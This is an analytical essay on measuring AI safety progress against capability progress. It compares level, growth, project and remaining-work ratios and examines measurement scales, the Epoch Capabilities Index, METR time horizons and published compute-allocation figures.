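# Measuring the ratio of AI safety progress to capability progress

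## Differential progress and the four ratios used to argue for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Capability is what a system can do, such as writing working software, proving a theorem or finding a security flaw in a computer network. Much of safety research concerns alignment, which one contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines as the AI trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do. The same contributor gives faster chips and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) as examples of progress in capability but not in alignment.

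The border is less clear than those examples suggest. The contributor points out that if "capability" covers anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition a very small subset of capability research. A narrower usage limits the word to what a system is able to do and leaves what it tries to do to alignment. Even then, one piece of research can advance both. A method that gets a model to follow instructions makes the model easier to control and also easier to use. People who do such research need a way to tell whether it makes the world safer, and a common one is to compare the size of the two effects.

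### From technologies to ideas

The comparison grew out of an old preference for defence over offence. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that one of the earliest examples may be the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

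The modern version dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks (roughly, risks of human extinction or permanent ruin). *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the relevant passage in full. Bostrom argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could cause an existential catastrophe. People can still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and potentially in what order. Bostrom therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, a policy he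 called differential technological development. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. The EA Forum entry *Differential progress* presents the proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought that technology was too narrow a category. They argued that a good outcome from AI that far surpasses human intelligence also depends on solving certain problems in decision theory (the theory of rational choice) and value theory before anyone builds the first such system. They called their wider idea differential intellectual progress. *Differential intellectual progress*, an encyclopaedia entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, gives their definition: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress".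 Applied to AI, this means that safety work should outpace capability work, so that safe superhuman AI comes before superhuman AI of an arbitrary kind.

The LessWrong entry also lists fields that increase risk (greater computing power, more efficient algorithms, large datasets and neuroscience) and fields that reduce it (computer security, methods of confining an AI and research on giving it friendly goals). It counts better algorithms as risk-increasing, though it acknowledges that they would also help people build a safe system. Its reason is that a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with something like the breadth of a human mind) requires both the AGI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unsafe one requires only the AGI.

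Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, treats differential technological development as a subset of differential intellectual progress, which is itself a subset of differential progress. Differential progress also includes changes that are not primarily intellectual, such as the spread of democracy. In arguments about AI research, nearly all the relevant changes are in knowledge, so differential progress there means advancing risk-reducing knowledge faster than risk-increasing knowledge.

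Nielsen finds that thoughtful people are certain of opposite answers about which knowledge makes the world safer and which makes it more dangerous. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme claimed that its apparently defensive missile shield would make the United States more likely to strike first, because the country would be less vulnerable to retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because it would help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today.

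Beckstead (2015) put rough numbers on that last case in *Differential Technological Development*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used the median answers from a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, which gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points of it due to advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the years 2015 to 2100 and assumed that advanced AI, once safely developed, would make them negligible. Each year sooner that AI arrived would then remove about 0.16 points of other risk. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, from 5 points to 2.5, each year sooner would also add 0.125 points of AI risk, slightly less than it removes. If fifteen years of research were enough to halve it, each year sooner would add about 0.167 points, slightly more than it removes. Beckstead had little confidence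 in the survey's figures and concluded that the net effect was unclear, which seems right.

### "More" in what sense

Researchers whose work makes models both safer and more powerful can use the idea of differential progress to argue that their work is good on net because it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. A variant of this argument is that researchers should deliberately speed up the capabilities that would help AI systems do alignment research. The discussion in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* includes the objection that the weaknesses that make current systems poor at alignment research, such as being bad at philosophy, resemble those that make them poor at AI research in general, so fixing them would speed up all AI research.

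The short defence infers from "more alignment than capability" that the research lowers risk, and from lower risk that it is good. Convergence Analysis gives a reason to treat the second inference separately. Slowing a technology that is very slightly risky and would greatly improve people's lives could count as differential progress and still be a mistake. The defence is stronger if it concludes only that the research is net-positive, in the sense that it lowers total risk after counting both its safety and capability effects. Even that conclusion depends on the first inference, and so on what "more" means.

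*Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020) lists several ways in which writers had discussed differential technological development. Some emphasised the ratio of progress rates, and some the ratio of remaining work. Others wanted to minimise the overlap between the capability to do harm and the desire to do it, or to put safe technology in place before anyone develops the unsafe kind. "Ratio of progress rates" is ambiguous, because a rate can be a number of units or a percentage. Talk of safety "catching up" or "falling behind" introduces a fourth ratio, between the totals for safety and capabilities. People seldom distinguish these four ratios.

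Let S be the total safety achieved so far and C the total capability. A project adds ΔS to safety and ΔC to capability. Let S\* be the amount of safety a dangerous system would need to be safe, and C\* the amount of capability at which a dangerous system exists.

| Ratio | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | S / C | Total safety with total capability |
| Growth ratio | (ΔS / S) / (ΔC / C) | Percentage growth of safety with percentage growth of capability |
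| Project ratio | ΔS / ΔC | What one project adds to safety with what it adds to capability |
| Remaining-work ratio | (S\* − S) / (C\* − C) | Safety work still to do with capability work still to do |

ΔS and ΔC are differences between the world with the project and the world without it. If a rival laboratory would have published the same technique a month later, the project's ΔC is small, even if the technique is very good. Likewise, ΔS is small if someone else would soon have made the same safety advance.

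Unlike the other three ratios, the remaining-work ratio is high when far more work remains on safety than on capability. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* calls it the "friendliness ratio", where FAI stands for friendly AI. In its example, 2,000 units of research remain for a friendly AI and 20 for an AGI, which gives a ratio of 100. According to the post, the units are "not precisely defined but are directly comparable". Their comparability is a large assumption, and the ratio of 100 is meaningless without it.

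### One project, four results

Suppose a field has 10 of the 100 units of safety it needs and 1,000 units of capability, and a dangerous system will exist once capability reaches 1,100. Should a project go ahead if it would add 1 unit of safety and 20 of capability?

The level ratio rises from 10/1,000 (0.0100) before the project to 11/1,020 (0.0108) after it, so by this measure safety is catching up.

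Safety has grown by 10% and capability by 2%, so the growth ratio is 5, and the authors can truthfully write that their work advances safety five times as fast as capability.

The project ratio is 1/20. Unit for unit, the project does twenty times as much for capability as for safety.

The last ratio divides the remaining safety work by the remaining capability work. Before the project, safety needed 90 more units, and capability needed 100 more to reach a dangerous system. The project supplies 1 unit of safety, about 1.1% of the remaining safety work, and 20 units of capability, or 20% of the remaining capability work. The ratio therefore rises from 90/100 (0.90) to 89/80 (1.11).

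So the project looks good on two of the ratios and bad on the other two, even though the facts are not in dispute. The results differ because the ratios require different amounts of safety progress for the project to look good.

Start with the level ratio. For a project that adds some capability (ΔC greater than zero), the ratio rises when

(S + ΔS) / (C + ΔC) > S / C.

Both denominators are positive, so one can multiply through by them:

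C × (S + ΔS) > S × (C + ΔC).

The term C × S stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves C × ΔS > S × ΔC. Dividing by C × ΔC gives

ΔS / ΔC > S / C.

A project raises the level ratio exactly when its project ratio exceeds the field's current level ratio. Similarly, a player's average rises after a match if the score in that match is above the average so far, even if the score was poor. Here the current level ratio is 0.01 and the project ratio is 0.05, so the project raises the level ratio.

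The growth ratio adds no independent support. Its formula, (ΔS/S)/(ΔC/C), equals (ΔS/ΔC)/(S/C), the project ratio divided by the level ratio. In the example, this is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The growth ratio exceeds 1 under exactly the condition just proved, so saying that safety grew faster in percentage terms is equivalent to saying that the level ratio rose.

By the same algebra, the remaining-work ratio falls (an improvement) exactly when ΔS/ΔC exceeds (S\* − S)/(C\* − C), provided that the project does not itself complete the capability work. In the example, this threshold is 0.90. The threshold is the average safety gain per unit of capability gain that all research from now on must achieve for safety to be complete by the time capability reaches the danger point.

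The threshold for the project ratio has to come from outside the ratio. Taken literally, "advances alignment more than capabilities" sets it at 1. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a similar idea, since he called developments that advance offence and defence equally neutral for security, except for work done by countries one identifies as responsible.

| Ratio | Result for the project | Project ratio needed to pass | Safety needed alongside 20 units of capability |
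|---|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | 0.0100 to 0.0108 | above 0.01 | more than 0.2 |
| Growth ratio | 5 | above 0.01 | more than 0.2 |
| Project ratio | 0.05 | above 1 | more than 20 |
| Remaining-work ratio | 0.90 to 1.11 | above 0.90 | more than 18 |

All four tests compare the same number, 0.05, with different thresholds. Each threshold is in effect a claim about how much safety progress offsets one unit of capability progress. People who argue from a ratio rarely defend that claim, and the lowest threshold in the table, 0.01, is hard to defend. It is the ratio of safety to capability that the field has accumulated so far, and nothing connects that ratio to the amount of safety needed to offset another step towards a dangerous system.

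A better candidate for the threshold is the ratio of yearly safety progress to yearly capability progress in the rest of the field. A project with exactly this ratio leaves the final level of safety unchanged. Suppose that, without the project, capability grows by 25 units a year and safety by half a unit. The remaining 100 units of capability take four years, and safety rises from 10 to 12. With the project, the remaining 80 units take 3.2 years, and safety rises from 11 to 12.6. The project brings the dangerous system forward by almost ten months but leaves slightly more safety in place when it arrives. If the field were instead adding 2.5 units of safety a year, the same project would lower the final total from 20 to 19. Safety ends far below 100 in both versions of the example. This test has the advantage of measuring safety when the danger arrives, but it treats any unit of safety work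 as a substitute for any other. Critics of the short defence reject that assumption because they think some alignment research needs years that no extra output elsewhere can replace.

### When safety lags, almost any mixed project passes

The rule for the level ratio sets the threshold at S/C, which has the awkward consequence that the threshold falls as safety lags further behind capability. The rule correctly passes pure safety work and fails pure capability work, but it also passes any mixed work whose ratio of safety to capability is higher than the field's current ratio, even if both ratios are tiny.

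In the invented field, a project passes if it adds more than one unit of safety per hundred units of capability. A project that adds 1 to safety and 99 to capability raises the level ratio from 10/1,000, or 0.01000, to 11/1,099, or 0.01001, so it passes. Safety is then at 11 of the 100 units needed, and capability is at 1,099 of 1,100.

If five teams instead carry out the original project in turn, each adding 1 unit of safety and 20 of capability, the level ratio rises every time and ends at 15/1,100, about 0.0136. Each team can correctly say that safety grew proportionally faster than capability during its project. After the fifth project, the dangerous system exists and safety is at 15 units out of 100. With more such projects, the ratio would keep rising towards 0.05, the project ratio, without reaching it.

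In a healthier field, where safety stands at 90 and capability at 100, a similar project might add 1 to safety and 2 to capability. Its project ratio of 0.5 is ten times that of the original project, yet it lowers the level ratio from 0.900 to 0.892. The test therefore becomes stricter as safety advances relative to capability. An argument for doing research in a dangerous period should be strictest where safety is weakest.

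Convergence Analysis claims that differential progress "always results in a net reduction in risks". If "differential progress" covers only developments that reduce risk on balance, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help a researcher decide whether a project qualifies. If it covers any case in which safety grows by a larger percentage than capability, the five teams are a counterexample, or at least we can't conclude from their ratios that they lowered the risk.

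The remaining-work ratio avoids this defect because its threshold rises as safety falls behind. With the friendliness ratio at 100, a project that adds 30 units of safety research and one unit of capability research still makes matters worse. It removes 1.5% of the remaining safety work but 5% of the remaining capability work, which raises the ratio from 100 to about 104. However, using the remaining-work ratio requires estimates of S\* and C\*. Nobody knows how much research would make a superhuman system safe, or how much stands between current systems and a dangerous one, and a modest change in either guess can reverse the result. If a dangerous system in the invented field needed 6,000 units of capability instead of 1,100, the remaining-work ratio would be 90/5,000, or 0.018, and the project, at 0.05, would pass.

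### What S and C could stand for

The example didn't specify units, but anyone who uses one of these ratios in practice has to. The easiest choice is effort, measured in money, researchers or computing power. Spending on safety and spending on capability are both in dollars, so ΔS/ΔC has a clear meaning, but a wasted grant counts as much as a successful one of the same size.

Treating S and C as knowledge is closer to what Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. S and C are then stocks of results, methods and insights, and a project adds to one or both. This knowledge has no unit, but the friendliness ratio assumes one. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, do produce numerical scores. However, a score for refusing dangerous requests and a score for mathematics are different kinds of numbers, and whether it makes sense to divide one by the other depends on the type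 of scale behind each.

Another approach measures safety by the capability a developer gives up to get it. A safeguard may lower a model's performance or make it slower and more expensive to run. Research that reduces these losses counts as safety progress, measured in units of capability.

The remaining candidate compares the probability of catastrophe that a project removes through its safety results with the probability that it adds through its capability results, as Beckstead's calculation did. Both effects are in the same unit, so no exchange rate is needed, but both have to be estimated. In Beckstead's case, the answer changed sign between fifteen and twenty years of safety research.

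## Which scales allow a ratio, and what commensurable means

All four ratios divide one number by another, which is meaningful only if both numbers come from scales that support division. Many familiar scales don't. For example, 10 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 5 degrees, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 41 degrees.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 sorted scales by how much we can change their numbers without losing the information they record. Measurement theorists call these changes permitted, or admissible, transformations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of inches and centimetres, which represent length equally well. Stevens argued for using only statistics that stay the same under such transformations.

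| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A statement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | "Diamond is harder than quartz" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | Celsius | "The rise from 20 to 30 degrees was half the rise from 100 to 120" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length, money, minutes | "This rope is twice as long as that one" |

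Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

The table contains a test of meaningfulness. A statement is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of scale. Ratio statements fail this test on an ordinal scale such as the Mohs scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explains is based on observing which materials can scratch others. Talc is numbered 1 and diamond 10, but diamond could be renumbered 1,000 without changing the result of any scratch test. "Ten times as hard as talc" therefore depends on the choice of numbers, not on the minerals. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* applies the same test to "n times as warm", which fails on both the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

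Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes formalised this idea in 1963, in work that Rizza (2025) describes. They treated a measurement scale as a mapping from objects to numbers that preserves the relations among the objects. If two mappings both preserve every relation, no observation of the objects can favour one of them. If a ratio differs between the two mappings, the difference comes from the choice of mapping.

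Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its modern users neglect the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. They were especially worried about software designers who used the scheme to guide the design of statistical packages. The test of meaningfulness doesn't depend on that use, since it rules out no calculation and only identifies conclusions that rest on an arbitrary choice.

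A number's scale type depends on what the number is supposed to stand for. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test has given 50% more correct answers than someone who gets 4, but Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better at maths. The score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but at best on an ordinal scale as a measure of ability.

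### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which is high if small gains in capability raise the score a lot. Lewis gives the formula:

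expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability, C_m, and a benchmark's difficulty, D_b. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling all of them while halving every slope. Benchmark results therefore can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Epoch AI chose both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the scale Epoch AI used at first.

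On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 150, and 174/150 is 1.16, but the claim that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable fails the test. If Epoch subtracted 110 from every score, every gap between models would be unchanged, but the ratio would be 64/40, or 1.6. Epoch AI itself calls absolute values of the index "meaningless by themselves".

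The ratio of one difference in scores to another doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning feature, so reasoning models have advanced about 2.3 times as fast. Claims about order don't depend on the zero or unit either. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

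Lewis doubts that even the differences between scores are meaningful. On the logistic curve, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark of average slope is three units above one that scores 27%, and a model at 50% is one unit above the 27% model. Those distances depend on the choice of curve, and other curves fit benchmark data just as well. If all benchmarks share a curve, changing it would alter only the fine detail of the scale. If each benchmark has its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect the design of the tests. The index is probably good enough to tell a large advance from a small one, but it would be rash to base a conclusion on a gap of a few points. Capability scores from principal component analysis also have an arbitrary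 zero.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures capability in minutes. The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, judged by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR had 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each one against the clock, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's value. It then ran each AI on the tasks and fitted a curve to the results. In a simple version of the model, the probability p that an AI completes a task of human length t satisfies

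log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where α is that AI's ability and β is the same for every AI. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

Time has a true zero, so the ratio of two time horizons is the same in minutes, hours or seconds. METR (2026) introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite in January 2026 with a table that lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), a ratio of 61.

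That multiple is meaningful, but it isn't very stable. The two models were about 26 times apart on the old suite and 61 times apart on the new one, which lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. A correction that METR made in March 2026 then cut recent models' values by up to 20%, which could reduce the 61 to about 49. The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor cancels in the ratio of two horizons.

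A horizon 61 times as long does not make GPT-5 61 times as capable. Ability is in the exponent of the formula, so each equal addition to α multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On METR's figures, about half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in that easier range.

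Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% reliability with records of real work at Google and OpenAI. It finds that models reach that reliability on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

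METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. It published an update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version has far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

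### One advance, two denominators

GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0 in the table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of faster progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by a factor of 1.19, while METR's time horizon rose by a factor of 61.

The two measures roughly agree on how much progress there was. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on its index went with roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. The 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then be about 4.8 doublings, or a factor of 29, which is close to the factor of 26 on METR's old task suite. A fixed number of points on one scale matches a fixed multiple on the other. Lewis concludes that the two charts are essentially the same, with a transformed vertical axis.

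The transformation does no harm on a chart but causes serious problems in the denominator of a ratio. Suppose that, over the same period, the time a skilled attacker needs to break a model's safeguards doubled from 10 hours to 20. We can say "doubled" because this invented safety measure is in hours. Did safety keep up with capability?

| Measure of capability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Multiple | Growth | Growth ratio if safety grew by 100% |
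|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI as published | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 | 19% | 5.2 |
| ECI with 110 subtracted from every score | 15.8 | 40.0 | 2.53 | 153% | 0.65 |
| METR time horizon, minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 61 | about 6,000% | 0.017 |

Safety grew five times as fast as capability on the published index but fell far behind it on the horizon scale. The middle row leads to the opposite conclusion from the top row, even though both contain the same information about the models.

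A percentage change is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, because it divides the change by the starting level. Percentages remove units, so a 19% rise in points can be reported alongside a 100% rise in hours without conversion. But if either scale is only an interval scale, both the growth ratio and the level ratio are meaningless.

Taking logarithms of the horizon, as METR's chart does, doesn't make the percentages meaningful. The base-2 logarithm of GPT-4's horizon is 1.8 in minutes and −4.1 in hours. Differences between logarithms are still valid, and GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 5.9 doublings in either unit. But the logarithm turns a ratio scale into an interval scale, because its zero falls at an arbitrary point, one minute or one hour.

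Even if the safety and capability scales both have a true zero, the growth ratio still relies on the assumption that a 1% gain in safety offsets a 1% gain in capability, which the theory of scales does not support.

### Why "more" needs an exchange rate

The project ratio uses only the changes a project makes, so it doesn't depend on where each scale puts its zero, and interval scales are enough. But its units don't cancel, so its value depends on the units chosen. If a project adds 2 hours to the time attackers need and half an hour to the model's time horizon, the ratio is 4, which looks like four times as much safety as capability. If attack time is measured in eight-hour working days and the time horizon is still in hours, the project adds 0.25 days of attack time and the ratio is 0.5.

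Measuring safety and capability in the same unit doesn't make them commensurable here. An hour of an attacker's work and an hour of task length are different quantities that share a unit, as torque and energy do in physics. An hour of the first need not offset the danger added by an hour of the second.

An exchange rate is what the comparison lacks. Let k be the amount of safety progress that offsets one unit of capability progress. The project passes if

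ΔS > k × ΔC.

Suppose someone has good reason to think each extra hour of horizon requires 6 more hours of protection. The project then needs 3 more hours of protection and supplies 2, so it fails. If protection is measured in working days, k changes from 6 to 0.75, and the project needs 0.375 days and supplies 0.25, so it still fails. The result doesn't depend on the units because k changes with them. "More safety than capability" is either shorthand for this inequality with a particular k or meaningless. The rate need not be constant, since an extra hour of horizon could matter far more near the point at which a system becomes dangerous.

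The remaining-work ratio gets its exchange rate from its two finishing points. Rearranged, the condition for it to fall is

ΔS / (S\* − S) > ΔC / (C\* − C).

Each side divides one difference by another on the same scale, so the comparison does not depend on the choice of zero or unit, even if safety and capability have nothing in common. Only the direction in which the ratio moves is meaningful, because its value, such as 0.90 in the invented field, still depends on the units.

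| Ratio | Needs true zeros? | Where its exchange rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | Yes | The totals accumulated so far |
| Growth ratio | Yes | The totals accumulated so far |
| Project ratio | No | Outside the ratio |
| Remaining-work ratio | No | Estimates of S\* and C\* |

On formal grounds, the remaining-work ratio is the best of the four for measures like the Epoch index. Its weakness is still that S\* and C\* have to be guessed.

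### Shared units, exchange rates and rankings

Safety and capability are commensurable if one common scale can measure both, directly or by conversion. Calling them commensurable could mean that both are amounts of one quantity with a shared unit, such as dollars spent or changes in the probability of catastrophe. It could also mean, more weakly, that they have different units and a justified exchange rate, as euros and dollars do.

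Outcomes can be ranked without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability, the failure of any ranking relation to hold. One job offer can be plainly better than another even if there is no common unit for their worth. Chang also argues that a comparison always needs a respect in which to compare. "Is this chess player better than that novelist?" has no answer until someone says better at what. "More safety than capability" also lacks such a respect, while "lower total risk" specifies one.

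To judge that a project is net positive, meaning that it lowers total risk, a person only has to rank the outcomes with and without it. They don't have to put safety and capability on a common scale or know how much lower the risk is.

The ranking still needs a justification. This is easy to give when a project improves safety and leaves capability unchanged. When both rise, calling the project net-positive assumes an upper limit on the exchange rate k. For a project that adds 1 unit of safety and 20 of capability, k must be below 0.05. If every defensible estimate of k lay between 0.01 and 0.04, the project would be net-positive whatever the exact figure. If the estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.2, the claim would be unsupported. A justified range for k can therefore be enough, and most joint results require at least that.

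Rankings aren't enough for decisions that involve several projects. A laboratory that has carried out one net-positive project and one net-negative one can't tell from those labels whether it has raised or lowered risk overall. A funder choosing between two net-positive projects can't tell from them which removes more risk per dollar. Both need to know how much each project changes risk, which requires at least an interval scale.

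Chang has also argued that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This could happen if "risk" covers several kinds of harm, such as human extinction and permanent dictatorship, and a project reduces one while raising the other. If risk is a single probability, any two risks can be ranked in principle, and the difficulty is in estimating them.

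The risk ratings that AI developers publish in words, such as "very low" and "low", are ordinal, so in principle they could supply the ranking, but nothing more. A developer could code the levels equally well as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 10 and 500, so a ratio of ratings is meaningless, and so is the claim that two one-level improvements are equally large. The ratings are also so coarse that a single research project will rarely move a model from one level to the next. If the rating is "low" both with and without the project, the project could have raised or lowered the risk.

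## Money, people and compute as measures of effort

Effort is the simplest candidate for S and C, and it is on a ratio scale whether measured in money, people or compute (the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models). An input ratio divides effort on safety by effort on capability over the same period.

Most published figures are shares, and the ratio of safety input to capability input depends on what they are shares of. If safety gets 6% of a company's research compute and capability gets the rest, the ratio is 6/94, or 0.064. If safety gets 6% of all the company's compute and half is used to serve customers, capability gets the remaining 44% and the ratio is 0.14.

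### What one developer has disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, is one of the fuller disclosures. It covers how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called the estimates conservative and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

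Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) takes the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for free users. This leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. If the July share held for the whole half-year and all of the remainder counts as research, about $360 million went to safety and $5.6 billion to capability. Both conditions are guesses, and neither sum includes salaries.

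A year earlier the same remainder was $1.2 billion. A company that kept safety at 6% would have spent nearly five times as much on both safety and capability in 2026 as in 2025, with an input ratio of 0.064 in both years. Whether that counts as keeping up depends on whether safety needs a fixed proportion of the effort or a fixed amount of work, which the ratio doesn't show.

One company's split between safety and capability work cannot represent the whole field. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A field-wide ratio would need the split inside the other companies and the money that foundations and governments spend on safety research elsewhere. A foundation's grants can be added to a company's chip bill because both are in dollars, but a grant that pays three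 researchers for a year buys something very different from a chip bill of the same size.

Models of AI development also include a safety share, which modellers usually have to assume. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research during rapid progress towards AI that outperforms top human experts. At "full speed", meaning without regulation, the laboratory gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The 5% is an illustrative assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) labels it "Assumed" and lists Anthropic's 6% next to it.

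Gan's 5% is a share of all compute, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. As a share of research compute, Gan's figure is 5/55, or 9%, about one and a half times Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure is about 4% of all compute if research takes two-thirds of the total. The ratio of safety compute to capability compute is therefore higher in Gan's hypothetical lab (0.10) than it was at Anthropic in that week of July (0.064).

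### What counts as safety

All these figures depend on how research is sorted into safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. They would count compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. According to Soni, Anthropic counted work that advanced both equally as capability work, which leaves room to count work that helps safety more than capability as safety. Gan counts alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing as safety research.

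The disputed categories are large. Preference training, which teaches a model from people's judgments of which of two answers is better, is a standard way to make a model follow its designers' intentions. It also makes the model more useful, so it is capabilities work by Dean and Larsen's rule and alignment work by Gan's description. Evaluations that check whether a model could help someone make a weapon do little for capability, but developers use evaluations of coding ability to decide what to train next. Interpretability research would count as safety work until someone used a finding to train models more efficiently. Security is hard to classify for a different reason. Protecting a model from theft doesn't make it more capable, but a company might do just as much of it to protect its business, without any concern for safety.

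Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical example of a company's disclosure, which shows how much the sorting rule can change a ratio. Capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and another 2% serves customers in a way that feeds back into training, for a capability total of 66%. Research with minimal effects on capability takes 4%, and safeguard classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, take another 4%. The remaining 26% serves customers or sits idle.

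| What counts as safety | Safety share | Capability share | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with minimal capability effects | 4% | 66% | 0.061 |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers | 8% | 66% | 0.12 |
| The same, plus 10 points of joint research moved out of capability | 18% | 56% | 0.32 |

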